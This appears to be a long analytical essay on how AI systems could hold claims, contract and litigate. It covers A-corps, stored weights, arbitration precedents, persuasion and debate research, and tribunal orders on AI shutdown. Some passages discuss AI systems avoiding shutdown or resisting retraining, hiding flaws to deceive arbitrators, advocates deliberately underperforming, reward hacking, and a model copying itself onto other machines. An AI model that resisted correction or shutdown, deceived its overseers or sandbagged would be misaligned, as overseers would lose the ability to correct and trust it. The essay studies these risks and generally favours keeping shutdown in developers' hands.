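It would help if the foundation described earlier held all the shares instead, under a charter that forbids it to take money out or close the company while a claim is open. The AI system could then hire its own lawyers and decide whether to settle, which it cannot do if the trustees hold the claim. As a registered legal person, the company would also fall within the New York Convention, although a foreign judge might still ask whether her own country recognises this kind of company.

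But this arrangement weakens thin identity. The human on the public record would be a trustee who neither profits from the company nor controls it. If the company caused great harm, making the trustee pay would seem unfair and probably achieve little. The more independent an A-corp is of its owner, the less the people it harms can gain by pursuing the owner. A legislature that created A-corps to make AI systems accountable might therefore refuse to let foundations own them, or might require a large deposit first.

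Arbel and colleagues consider the legal step modest, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. But the registry doesn't exist yet, and they expect voluntary adoption would not be enough, because a launderer is happy to deal with an anonymous agent and an honest merchant may prefer not to ask. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check that the agents they deal with are registered.

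### A reputation needs a lasting name

As described earlier, Salib thinks reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly. For that to work, customers must be able to recognise whoever broke the last promise. Nobody will meet the January instance again, so it has no reputation to lose. The model as a whole has a reputation, but it covers too much. If a fraudster instructs one instance to cheat, customers may stop trusting thousands of honest ones, and the fine-tuned successor may inherit a good name it did not earn.

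An A-corp would have a lasting name, and customers could look up its past awards. But the name belongs to the company, and the manager could give the company's key to a different model without any change in the registry that a customer would notice. Customers face the same problem when a restaurant keeps its name after the chef leaves, and they mostly manage.

Starting again under a new name is a more serious problem. Suppose an A-corp can gain $80,000 by cheating a customer, and a replacement company costs $500. Cheating is profitable unless the replacement loses at least $79,500 by being new, for example because customers demand large deposits from companies without a record. Honest newcomers would have to pay those deposits too. Public awards help, since a customer who can see a company's losses in arbitration can also offer easier terms to one with a long, clean record.

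For now, customers have no dependable way to check who they are dealing with. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that safety controls depend on.

### Keeping a copy somewhere safe

Copying does make an AI claimant harder to destroy. Suppose holders in three countries each keep the model's weights, and each has a 20% chance of losing or deleting them within ten years. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.8%. A developer that expected the claimant to survive would have less to gain from retiring it.

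A stored copy cannot do much alone. Arbel and colleagues compare weights without resources to DNA in a test tube, because somebody has to pay for computers and run the weights on them. The copy would also contain no record of the drug deal unless somebody had saved the conversations. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. That commitment will reassure a model only if it regards the weights as itself, and Anthropic's copies would not help a model in a dispute with Anthropic.

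It is also unclear whether the copy would be the same party as the original. *The Pando Problem*, named after a grove of aspens that is a single organism, asks whether a clone planted somewhere else would still be part of it. A contract can avoid the question by leaving the claim with an A-corp or a foundation, so that the stored copy doesn't have to inherit anything. Lawyers could still run the copy to find out what the original would have wanted and to help them understand the records.

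The developer doesn't have to stop improving its models. Salib suggested to Filan that a company could leave the original model running with its rights and train a copy. He added that the original might still object, since a more capable copy would compete with it for the same work.

Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce. Humans need a lot of time and money to raise a child, while an AI system can copy itself almost as easily as a file, so without oversight AI systems could soon outnumber people many times over. Salib and Goldstein worry most about copies that coordinate easily with one another, because such coordination could remove the incentives that make trade with humans more attractive than conflict. A right to keep a copy running abroad for the sake of a $1 million claim could turn into the right to reproduce that they oppose.

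A sealed copy would avoid most of this. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law might require AI systems to share copies of their weights with regulators, so a regulator could hold the copy for both purposes. The contract could allow the copy to run only on the tribunal's order, one instance at a time, until the case ended. An AI party would prefer a regulator outside the developer's country. The developer would probably resist, since its weights may be the most valuable thing it owns, and anyone who stole them could run as many instances as they could afford.

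## Can a tribunal judge a party that argues better than it can?

The developer in the drug case could argue that it owes nothing because the design was worthless. Three arbitrators would then have to decide whether the molecule does what its designer promised. The designer probably understands the chemistry better than anyone else involved, and it can write a thousand pages of reply overnight. How close the arbitrators get to the truth will depend heavily on how well the developer's lawyers and experts can answer.

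### Why judges don't have to find the truth alone

Arbitrators usually know little about gas plants or molecules when a case begins, and they leave most of the investigating to the two sides. Each side looks for evidence that supports its own case and for mistakes in the other's. A team of experts may need a month to find a mistake in ten thousand pages, but an arbitrator can often confirm it in an hour.

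Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on verifiable evidence from parties who only want to win. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate one of the results, all the relevant information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Lawsuits usually meet this condition, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other. But Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth, although strongly opposed interests help.

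A tribunal can rely on an adversarial hearing only if, for every fact that could change the result, some party wants the tribunal to know it, can find it, and can present it in a form the tribunal can check.

Suppose the drug design has a hidden flaw that makes it worthless. The developer's experts find it with probability d, and the arbitrators independently notice it with probability t. The probability that at least one group finds it is 1 − (1 − d)(1 − t). If d is 0.9 and t is 0.3, this is 93%. If the AI system hides the flaw well enough to lower d to 0.1, the probability falls to 37%, even though the arbitrators are as able as before.

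This changes the system's incentives. Suppose a good design always earns the $1 million and a worthless one earns it unless the flaw comes out. A worthless design then brings in $70,000 on average against the capable developer and $630,000 against the outmatched one. If a good design costs the system $500,000 worth of effort, honest work pays better in the first case and cheating pays better in the second. The figures are invented, but a developer that expected to be outmatched would have good reason not to sign. Full escrow would not reassure it, since the tribunal's decision would still determine who gets the money.

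The AI system can also be the weaker party. A developer can use hundreds of copies of its newest model for its defence, while the foundation that represents an older, retired system may have two lawyers and a small budget. In that case the system is likely to lose even if its claim is honest.

### What happened to Nigeria

Human tribunals have already failed like this. In January 2010 Nigeria signed a 20-page agreement with Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company that two Irish businessmen had set up in the British Virgin Islands. Nigeria was to supply natural gas for 20 years, and P&ID was to build plants to process it. Nigeria supplied no gas and P&ID built no plants. P&ID then began arbitration under a clause in the contract, not under an investment treaty.

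Nigeria and Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID) each named an arbitrator, and Lord Hoffmann, a former judge of Britain's highest court, presided. In 2017 the tribunal ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion, with Nigeria's nominee dissenting. Interest at 7% had raised the debt to more than $11 billion by the time the English High Court ruled on Nigeria's challenge. In *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*, Knowles (2023) held that P&ID had obtained the awards "only by practising the most severe abuses of the arbitral process" (quoted in the New Law Journal). Bribery lay behind the one-sided contract, and during the arbitration P&ID had kept copies of Nigeria's confidential legal documents. The court set the award aside, though Fenwick Elliott's *The English High Court sets aside multibillion-dollar arbitral award* stresses that such challenges must meet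 a high standard.

Knowles wrote, "Even without the dishonest behaviour of P&ID, Nigeria was compromised." He found that Nigeria's lawyers in the arbitration were not corrupt, but that some did not work to the standard needed. Nigeria's experts had not done the necessary work, and its politicians and officials had not made sure the country took a proper part. At the hearing on damages, Nigeria's lead barrister failed to put necessary points to the experts.

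Knowles did not blame this on the quality of the arbitrators, whom he described as "of the greatest experience and standing". They allowed Nigeria more time where they felt they could and applied pressure where they felt they should. But they took "a very traditional approach", relying on what the parties brought them, and he concluded that the arbitration "was a shell that got nowhere near the truth". He asked whether the tribunal should have intervened more when Nigeria's lawyers were plainly getting no instructions, but left the answer to the arbitration community.

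The truth came out because courts ordered P&ID and others to hand over documents, and because Nigeria spent enormous sums on its challenge, which went to an eight-week trial. Knowles said he was "acutely conscious of how readily the outcome could have been different". He said it might have been if P&ID had not kept Nigeria's legal documents, or if one witness statement had been a little more cautious.

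The P&ID case is discouraging for disputes with AI systems in two ways. First, P&ID's barrister argued that the law gives no remedy to a party whose honest lawyer makes a mess of the case, and Knowles called this "Blunt and correct". An AI party that won by arguing better, without bribery or forgery, would keep its award. Second, Nigeria escaped an $11 billion debt only because an English court could look closely at how P&ID had won. If the award had come from ICSID, no national court could have reopened it. AI parties have reason to want court review as narrow as possible, because human judges would carry it out.

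### How persuasive are AI systems?

P&ID's advantage came from bribery and an opponent that barely took part, but AI systems might have an advantage even over opponents who try hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

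The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind afterwards.

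The 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better, trailing the AI systems by 5.9 points on policy questions. In the last experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

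The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally. The most worrying result for a tribunal is that people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

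### Would arbitrators be harder to persuade?

An arbitrator is in a much better position than these participants, who talked for about 14 minutes, heard one side and had nothing at stake. An arbitrator has months, documents, expert witnesses and an opposing lawyer whose job is to attack every claim. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. An arbitrator who writes the award long after the hearing may be much less influenced by what impressed her there, although she can still reread the written arguments.

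Hackenburg and colleagues did not test professional judges, and they suggest that people may do better face to face, for example in courtrooms. But much of an arbitration is in writing, where AI systems are strongest. Legal training doesn't remove the usual biases either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that trained judges anchor on the first figure they hear and make errors with statistics.

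The advantage probably carries over in a weaker form, mostly on questions that the arbitrators cannot check themselves. An AI system will struggle to persuade three lawyers that a contract with a March deadline meant May. It has a better chance of persuading them that an unexpected result in a chemical test was harmless. Making many claims also helps the system, because the opposing side has limited time to check them. If the system makes 400 factual claims and the developer has time to check only 100 of them at random, a false claim that decides the case has a three-in-four chance of going unchecked.

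Replacing the arbitrators with AI systems would not avoid the problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far AI models that decide legal disputes follow the stronger advocate instead of the law and the facts. A good judge, human or AI, has to be open to a compelling argument but not so impressionable that the better advocate always wins.

### Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

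The best-known remedy is to give the tribunal a second AI system that argues the other side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI model picks the winner. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it gains by exposing the other's lies. In theory, this makes honesty the best way to win, provided that lies are harder to defend than to refute. As in a lawsuit, an opponent that understands the technical subject can expose false claims the tribunal would otherwise miss.

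The early results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two experiments from 2024. In one, by Khan and colleagues, debate helped judges who could not see the text that a question was about, because the debaters could quote it. In the other, the judges could see everything, and the gains were small. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which extra help for human judges gave no overall advantage over letting them consult a single modern model. It also identifies no published test in which such a method had beaten that baseline with human judges.

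That baseline is optimistic for a court, because the single model was free to give the answer it thought correct, while a litigant argues for whichever answer serves its interests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested the harder situation. People chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and by design, about half started with a mistaken general belief. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued, one for each statement, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an assigned statement and answered questions, accuracy did not improve.

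A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for a $1 million award. Panels did better. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments after the debate, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. An arbitral panel could therefore have each of its three members write down a provisional decision before they talk, which would take little effort.

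Liu and colleagues had AI systems argue about detective stories with known culprits and gave one side a rhetorical trick: an early framing to anchor the reader, a logical fallacy, unnecessary jargon or extra length. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so those in a typical debate may be less effective, but a system that can test thousands of drafts would presumably select its tricks the same way.

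Two other experiments, with weaker AI models as the judges, help explain when debate works. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. A judge then decided whether each answer was correct, either with a critic's comments or after hearing only the first model's defence of its answer. The critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that balances both kinds of error, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, treating its comments as testimony. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

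In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems for the approval of a weaker judge, and it soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge. When a critic attacked each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But in early trials the critic won almost every time simply by writing more. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they admit that the limit also keeps the critic from explaining difficult points properly.

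Limits on length also removed the AI systems' advantage over the debaters, so they helped in two very different experiments. Tribunals can already limit the length of written arguments. In a dispute with an AI party, a strict limit on pages and on the number of factual claims would probably do more good than another round of hearings, though it would also hurt an honest party whose case is complicated.

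### Whose side is the human side's AI system on?

Suppose the developer hires an AI advocate as capable as the system it is fighting. The two sides are matched again, and the advocate is able to find the hidden flaw. But the developer cannot judge the advocate's work any better than it could judge the drug design, so it has to trust that the advocate is trying.

An advocate that wants the other side to win can, without lying, leave out the one objection that matters and argue the others well. Nigeria accused one of its own lead barristers of deliberately underperforming in the arbitration. Knowles rejected the accusation but thought Nigeria's lawyers had acted responsibly in making it. Such a suspicion is hard to settle even about a human barrister, because poor work looks much the same whatever the reason for it.

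An AI advocate might hold back for a few reasons. If the developer uses its own best model, the advocate may run on the same weights as the claimant and share some of its goals. A model that wants money to go to animal welfare might not try hard to stop a copy of itself from sending $1 million there. An advocate from another company could have different loyalties. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI systems could tilt contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A company that sells AI systems to both sides of thousands of disputes would have considerable influence over the results, and it might prefer rulings that suit AI companies in general.

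Training may produce a limited kind of loyalty. In one test, Kenton and colleagues gave a model instructions meant to make it misbehave, and training it to win the debate still made its answers more accurate. That is encouraging, but a bad instruction is probably easier to train away than a goal the model has reason to hide.

The developer can also check its advocate before the case begins. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether a critic spots errors better than the judge does. The developer could plant 20 known flaws in old drug designs and see how many the advocate reports. This would show which flaws the advocate can find, but not whether it will report them in a real case, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only during it.

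A better safeguard is to hire several advocates from different companies and pay each for every serious flaw that the tribunal or an independent laboratory confirms. One loyal advocate is then enough to expose a flaw, as long as someone can check it. Paying for confirmed flaws also discourages the flood of weak objections that Kenton and colleagues saw.

The AI party needs the same protection. A foundation with no access to a capable model would be at as great a disadvantage as Nigeria was, while the developer could run as many advocates as its spare computers allow. The contract could require the developer to pay into an account that buys each side the same amount of computing time, on models that each side chooses. Equal computing time doesn't guarantee equal skill, but the requirement is easy to write into a contract, and a court can check whether the developer paid.

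### Checking a proof instead of weighing an argument

Another approach gives the parties less to argue about. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose contracts that a computer enforces while the work is under way. The AI agent works inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock. Before any action the contract covers, it has to supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the terms. A small program checks the proof, and if the proof fails, the action doesn't happen. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking it is easy, so the more capable party does the difficult part.

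In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. Arguing well would not help the agent, because the checker accepts only proofs. Once the agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases €300 from escrow without asking the family. If 30 days pass first, the family gets the money back.

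The parties still have to trust the Airlock and its description of the outside world, and some terms need judgment. No formula can tell whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, such as a fixed AI model with fixed instructions, and treat its verdict as the truth. An agent that can't persuade the proof checker may still influence the expert, for instance with flattering photographs. In the drug case, a program could confirm that the design file had arrived on time and that the molecule scored well in an agreed simulation, but not that the drug would work in patients.

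Exact terms also favour whoever drafts them. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Knowles made a related point about P&ID, attributing the form of its contract to "a complete imbalance in the contributions of the parties". He added that this also happens without bribery, wherever the parties' experience or resources are grossly unequal. A developer negotiating with a more capable system would therefore want its own advocate before signing, when mistakes are easier to fix.

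### Who has to prove what, and how much a win is worth

A tribunal can use the same idea without special software by putting the burden of proof on whichever side has the advantage on an issue. In the drug case, the AI system argues better and knows the molecule, while the developer controls the conversation records, the server logs and the accounts.

The developer should have to produce the records. If it has deleted logs that it promised to keep, the tribunal can assume the logs would have helped the AI system's case. Knowles thought disclosure had made it possible to reach the truth about P&ID, and an AI party whose whole history is stored on its opponent's machines needs disclosure even more.

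The system should have to show, with evidence that others can reproduce, that the design works, for example through a test in an independent laboratory. In the earlier example, a test that catches 90% of flaws raises the chance of exposing a bad design from 37% back to about 94%, even if the developer's experts are badly outmatched. The rule must require a reproducible result rather than a convincing explanation. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so an arbitrator's feeling that she understands the chemistry is poor evidence that the explanation is correct.

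An arbitrator's doubts can help show when she is likely to be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with human judges, people were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A tribunal could therefore reject any technical claim from the stronger side unless every member was highly confident in it. Some true claims would then fail because nobody could explain them simply enough, and an AI system would ask for more money to cover that risk. The tribunal could also still accept false claims, since even the confident judges were wrong a quarter of the time.

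Caps on awards limit the damage from the mistakes that remain. Suppose an AI system with a worthless design claims $50 million for its fee and lost opportunities. If it has a 63% chance of deceiving the tribunal, the claim is worth $31.5 million on average. If the contract caps the award at the $1 million price, that falls to $630,000. In P&ID, which had no cap, a company that had built nothing won a sum large enough to matter to Nigeria's entire federal budget.

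A cap also cuts off honest claims above the limit. That is tolerable for an AI party whose promised payment equals the cap, but less so for a town with $10 million of damage from a faulty water system. The parties could cap claims for unpaid fees but not for physical damage, or allow an award above the cap only after a public hearing and full court review. Knowles suggested that arbitrations involving states might need to be more visible when so much public money is at stake.

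None of this is needed when the developer simply hasn't paid. If the contract required $1 million to reach the foundation's account by 1 March, a bank statement settles the matter, and skilled argument could add very little. The developer might argue that the contract was void or that the design had a flaw, but the tribunal can apply a rule that the buyer pays on the due date and brings any complaint about quality as a separate claim. That rule would protect an AI system from a developer with better advocates, and it would equally protect a developer that had paid in full and had the receipt.

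## Which promises could such a tribunal enforce?

Even a tribunal that finds out the truth cannot enforce every promise. Suppose the developer and the AI system in the drug case also promise never to attack each other. Salib and Goldstein think neither could rely on this promise, because it is too big for ordinary courts to enforce. If one side broke it, they write, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". An attacker that won would have destroyed the court along with its opponent, and one that lost would already have suffered more than any court could impose, so the prospect of an award would not deter an attack.

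A breach of an ordinary trade leaves the legal system intact. If the developer takes the drug design and withholds the computing time it promised in return, the courts still work and can seize the developer's money. Many promises fall between this case and one where the breach itself disables the courts.

| What the developer promises | What is left after a breach | What an award could do |
|---|---|---|
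| To pay $1 million for the drug design | Courts, a claimant and the developer's money | Make the developer pay |
| To keep the model's weights and records | The same, but the weights may be gone for good | Make deleting them expensive |
| To give this model two years of computing time | The same, but perhaps no model to use it | Replace the computing time with money |
| Never to retrain the model or switch it off | The same, but perhaps nobody who wants the money | Put a price on the decision |
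| Never to attack AI systems | Perhaps no courts | Nothing |

Enforcement also depends on the size of the attack. If an AI system steals $10 million from a bank, the bank and the courts survive, so the bank can sue. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, want AI systems to be able to sue over injuries for a related reason. Without that right, humans could threaten an AI system into any contract they liked.

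Investment treaties are a poor guide to the top row of the table. They mainly protect investors against a government's use of its public powers, such as seizing a mine. *Expropriation* (Dolzer 2022) describes a claim over a waste-disposal concession in Acapulco, where the city had not paid its bills. The tribunal held that this was not a taking of property, because any private party can fail to perform a contract. So if a government ran the hardware in the drug case and simply didn't pay, the AI system would have no claim for expropriation. It would need an arbitration clause in the contract itself, like the one P&ID had. A treaty for AI parties would have to cover unpaid bills first and be much more careful about public powers.

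### When money is a poor substitute

The loser of an ICSID case has to comply with every term of the award, but Article 54 of the convention requires other member states to enforce only its obligations to pay money. Britain's *Arbitration (International Investment Disputes) Act 1966* has the same limit, so if a tribunal ordered a government to switch a model back on, no court in London would have to enforce the order. The New York Convention, which would apply to a private developer, has no such limit, but a judge in Singapore would struggle to supervise a data centre in Virginia.

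Money can compensate a mining company for losing a mine because the company wanted the mine for its income. Arbitrators can estimate that income. ICSID's *Quiborax S.A. and Non Metallic Minerals S.A. v. Plurinational State of Bolivia* (2015), an award over a mining concession, does so from the mineral reserves, likely output, prices, costs and the discount rate for future income. If the arbitrators get the figure right, the shareholders are about as well off as if Bolivia had left the mine alone.

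An AI system may want something that money cannot replace. Suppose a developer promises a system two years of computing time, which the system uses to work on a mathematical problem. After a month, the developer finds that the same machines could earn $3 million running a newer model. A tribunal would probably value the promise at the market price of the lost computing time, a little under $1 million. The developer could pay that, retire the old model and still be about $2 million better off, while the system would be left with a sum it might never have accepted in exchange for the promise.

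A tribunal also needs to know who receives the money if the developer has deleted or retrained the system. If the contract doesn't name a recipient, the developer may have the strongest claim, because it owns whatever the system had. The system should therefore give its instructions when it signs, while it still has the goals that led it to make the deal. It could tell the foundation to rent machines and continue the mathematical work if the weights survive, and otherwise to give the money to a named university. These instructions do little for a system that wants to solve the mathematical problem itself.

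### Protecting a claim while the case is running

Article 47 of the ICSID Convention lets a tribunal "recommend" interim measures because some harms happen before it can decide the case. Despite the word "recommend", tribunals use this power to give orders, and one told a government to stop prosecuting people.

Quiborax, a Chilean company, mined the mineral ulexite in southern Bolivia. *Bolivia ordered to suspend criminal proceedings in its ongoing dispute* (Whitsitt, 2010) reports that Bolivia cancelled the concession in 2004 and that arbitration began in October 2005. In December 2008 a Bolivian agency filed a criminal complaint against people connected with the claim, including the company's business partner and its lawyers. The agency alleged that some of them had forged the minutes of a 2001 shareholders' meeting to make Quiborax look like a shareholder, so that it could use the treaty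 between Chile and Bolivia.

The ICSID tribunal saw signs that Bolivia was prosecuting people connected to Quiborax because of the arbitration. In 2004 a committee of ministries had recommended looking for flaws in the concession to use as a defence. The prosecutors treated the arbitration as the harm caused by the alleged crime. After a judge declined to jail a business partner, David Moscoso, two ministers brought criminal charges against the judge. Another court then set Moscoso's bail at $300,000. He confessed, received a two-year sentence and was immediately pardoned. His confession also prevented him from testifying for Quiborax, because he could not legally contradict it.

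The tribunal asked whether the claimants had a right that needed protecting, whether the matter could wait for the final award, whether damages could repair the harm, and whether that harm outweighed the harm an order would do to Bolivia. It rejected some of the claimants' arguments. For example, it found that the prosecutions did not put "intolerable pressure" on them, since they no longer had a business in Bolivia. But people facing prosecution for helping to bring the case were unlikely to testify in it, and damages could not make up for a hearing without witnesses. A pause would harm Bolivia less, since it could resume the prosecutions afterwards. In February 2010 the tribunal ordered Bolivia to suspend the prosecutions until the arbitration ended.

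Mondaq's *ICSID Arbitrators* calls this kind of interim order "a remarkable exception" to a state's power to police its own territory. It is also hard to enforce, because Article 54 obliges member states to enforce awards, and the convention's definition of an award does not mention interim measures. In 2011 the claimants asked for a declaration that Bolivia had broken its obligations, and the tribunal had to consider in its final award whether Bolivia had breached Article 47. IISD's *Quiborax awarded US$50 million against Bolivia, one-third of initial claim* reports the compensation for the mine.

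A developer could damage the evidence less visibly than Bolivia did. An AI system is often the best witness to its own deal, and its developer could retrain it until it gave a different account. The effect would be much like that of Moscoso's confession, but there would be no prosecutor or bail hearing to alert anyone. An order to keep an unaltered copy of the weights and the conversation records would easily pass the Quiborax tests, because money cannot replace lost evidence and storage is cheap.

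### Can a tribunal stop an emergency shutdown?

An AI party might ask for much more than a stored copy, such as a tribunal order requiring the developer to keep it running until the case is over.

The Quiborax tests distinguish fairly clearly between switching a system off and deleting its weights. If the developer has saved the weights, it can switch the system back on later, so the system mostly loses time. Damages can often make up for lost time, though not if the system's work had a deadline. Deleting the weights is permanent. A tribunal that followed Quiborax could therefore forbid deletion and leave the developer free to switch the system off.

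The balance of harms also favors allowing the shutdown. Suppose a shutdown for the length of the case would cost the system $1 million, but the system, if left running, might do $10 billion of damage by breaking into other companies' computers. Keeping it on does more expected harm than good if the chance of that damage exceeds one in 10,000. Three arbitrators cannot tell a risk of one in 5,000 from a risk of one in 20,000, and the system would be arguing for the lower figure.

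Tribunals are also too slow. The Quiborax claimants asked for an urgent order on 2 October 2009. The tribunal refused it three days later, which is fast for arbitrators, but did not decide the fuller request until late February 2010. An engineer who sees a model copying itself onto other machines has to act within minutes.

The contract should therefore let the developer switch the system off at any time without permission. In return, the developer would have to save the weights and records and explain the shutdown to the tribunal within, say, a week. A dishonest developer could invent an emergency, but it would gain little if the debt survived the shutdown and the money was already in escrow. The tribunal could review the reasons afterward, without delaying the shutdown.

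### Philip Morris against Uruguay

Governments also decide whether AI systems may run, and an AI party might want to bring claims against them. Such claims would raise the best-known complaint about investor-state arbitration, that it discourages governments from regulating. EJIL: Talk!'s *Philip Morris v Uruguay* describes the criticism that investment treaties have intruded on governments' legitimate power to make rules.

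Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each cigarette packet and allowed companies to sell only one variant of each brand, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), which supports such rules. Uruguay introduced the second rule to stop smokers from believing that some variants were safer. In February 2010, two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group and their Uruguayan subsidiary began an ICSID case under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, claiming at least $25.7 million. According to SEATCA's *Phillip Morris loses tough on tobacco lawsuit in Uruguay*, they wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules, exempt the company from them, or pay $22 million, the amount after they reduced their claim.

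The tribunal dismissed all of Philip Morris's claims against Uruguay in July 2016. Roosevelt Forward's *What the Close Decision on Philip Morris Tells Us About ISDS* (2016) quotes its finding that the rules were "a valid exercise by Uruguay of its police powers", a government's ordinary authority to protect the public. The arbitrators declined to second-guess the public health experts or the Uruguayan courts that had already heard the dispute. According to IPKat (2016), an intellectual property blog, the expropriation claim failed because it was enough that the rules aimed to reduce smoking and "were capable of contributing" to that. Uruguay did not have to prove a direct causal link, as IISD notes in welcoming the award. Even Born, the arbitrator Philip Morris had appointed, agreed with most of this and differed on two limited issues in his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016).

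Winning was still expensive for Uruguay. The tribunal ordered the companies to pay for the arbitration and to pay Uruguay $7 million. *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A*, a scholarly summary, puts that at 70% of the country's legal costs. Uruguay must therefore have spent about $10 million over six years to defeat a $22 million claim, and was left about $3 million out of pocket.

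Uruguay's lawyers, Foley Hoag, said that governments "need no longer fear the risks or costs" of such a challenge. The Mandarin's *Plain packaging*, which quotes them, also mentions Papua New Guinea, a country that has trouble paying for basic health services and has faced the prospect of similar lawsuits. Suppose a government like that expects a 10% chance of losing a $25 million claim, and the same legal costs as Uruguay. It would pay $35 million in all if it lost and $3 million if it won, or $6.2 million on average. It therefore has a reason to drop any rule that it values at less than $6.2 million, even though it would probably win.

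### What if AI parties could bring such claims?

Suppose a government requires developers to retrain every model that can design dangerous viruses, and 1,000 AI parties claim compensation. They should all lose under the reasoning in the Uruguay case, because the rule targets a real danger and retraining can reduce it. But if each defence cost as much as Uruguay's, the government would spend $10 billion. It would recover $7 billion only if the losers could pay, and many AI parties would have no assets. A tribunal could hear the claims together, as in *Abaclat*, and require every claimant to deposit money for costs before starting the case.

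The deference that protected Uruguay might also be less secure. Uruguay had the support of the World Health Organization and a large body of evidence that warnings on packets work. Evidence that a particular kind of retraining makes a model safer is usually much thinner, and the claimants might be better than the government at finding its flaws. A test that requires only that a rule could help, without proof that it has, would therefore matter more in these cases than it did for tobacco.

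Developers might use AI parties to attack rules that the developers dislike. Philip Morris tried something similar against Australia, but the tribunal refused to hear its claim because, in IISD's summary, the company had restructured itself solely to gain a treaty's protection. A treaty for AI parties would need the same defence against claims arranged by developers.

One solution is to put shutdown, retraining and safety rules outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. This is cheap, and nobody has to argue about whether a rule is reasonable. But a developer could escape a debt by calling what it did a shutdown. In the drug case, retiring the model would be enough to do this. The exclusion should therefore cover the decision to switch a system off but not money the system had already earned.

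Another solution is to exempt genuine safety measures. Under the United States' model investment treaty, which Dolzer quotes, general, non-discriminatory rules to protect health, safety or the environment do not count as indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". That exemption fits a law covering every model above some level of capability, but not a decision to shut down one model that has misbehaved, which necessarily singles out a claimant. The tribunal would have to decide whether safety was the real reason for the shutdown, with most of the evidence in the developer's hands. The Quiborax tribunal faced a similar problem and said it was in no position to determine whether the forgery charges had a legitimate basis.

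The remaining option is to let the measure go ahead and require compensation. International law takes roughly this approach to expropriation, allowing a government to take foreign property if it meets certain conditions, including paying compensation. Under such a rule, a developer could switch off any model it wanted to, and the only dispute would be over how much it owed.

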